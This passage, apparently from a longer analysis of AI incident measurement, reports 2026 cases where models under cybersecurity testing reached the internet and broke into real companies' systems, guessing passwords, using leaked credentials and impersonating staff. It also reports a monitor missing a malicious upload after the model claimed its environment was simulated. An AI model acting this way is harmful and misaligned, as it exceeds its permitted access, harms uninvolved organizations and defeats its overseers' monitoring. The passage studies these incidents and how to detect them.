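The disclosures began on July 21, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Within a day it had found three cases, involving six of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude reached the open internet and gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

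Anthropic's first review missed a set of runs even though the company had the transcripts. Its staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organization, and one contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar severity.

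Capture-recapture can't reliably show that no intrusions were missed here. It would estimate a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, but it assumes the two lists are independent, and these were not, because both searches looked for signs of internet access. Four cases are also too few to show that the wider search was thorough. A search that catches only 47% of intrusions would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If Anthropic used the known cases to design the search, finding them again is even weaker evidence.

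The press broke the news of the Meta incident. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account.

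Google's intrusions happened in May but became public only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in a public repository. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, says that in late July it notified the companies whose models were involved. Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. For about seven weeks, a count of public disclosures would have shown several cases at Anthropic and none at Google, even though people in the industry knew about both.

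These counts are a poor way to compare the companies' models. Anthropic has the most known cases partly because it searched so many transcripts and published the results. Anthropic's four intrusions, Google's three and Meta's one all occurred in tests with Irregular, where setup mistakes had left the models connected to the internet. Because these eight cases share a cause, they provide much less evidence about how often models make such intrusions than eight independent failures would.

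Even full logging of all 10,000 deployments in the invented fleet would have missed these eight cases, because they happened in test environments. In Anthropic's tests, at least, the company had deliberately left off the safeguards it applies to customers' use. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, so the cases don't belong in an estimate of the customers' incident rate. But they do show what the models can do when a task pushes them toward an attack and the usual safeguards are missing.

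Sampling the test runs would probably have missed them too. A random 2% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had an 11% chance of including any of the six found in the first review. To be 95% sure of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to examine about 55,000 runs (39%). An automatic search of all the runs was far more effective, and OpenAI's disclosure had shown Anthropic what to search for.

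Detailed records don't guarantee that a monitor will recognize an intrusion. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that claim. A developer that relied on similar monitors in its 200 instrumented deployments could overlook the same behavior there.

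In a more recent case, according to the AI Incident Database, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of the research organization Epoch AI in late October and impersonated its staff. Epoch made the incident public in November. Trajectory says the agents used publicly available models, so this could have happened in a customer deployment. If Trajectory had been one of the fleet's 10,000 customers, a random sample of 200 would have had a 2% chance of including it. Epoch didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which ones were involved, so a developer reading the report wouldn't know whether to look in its own fleet.
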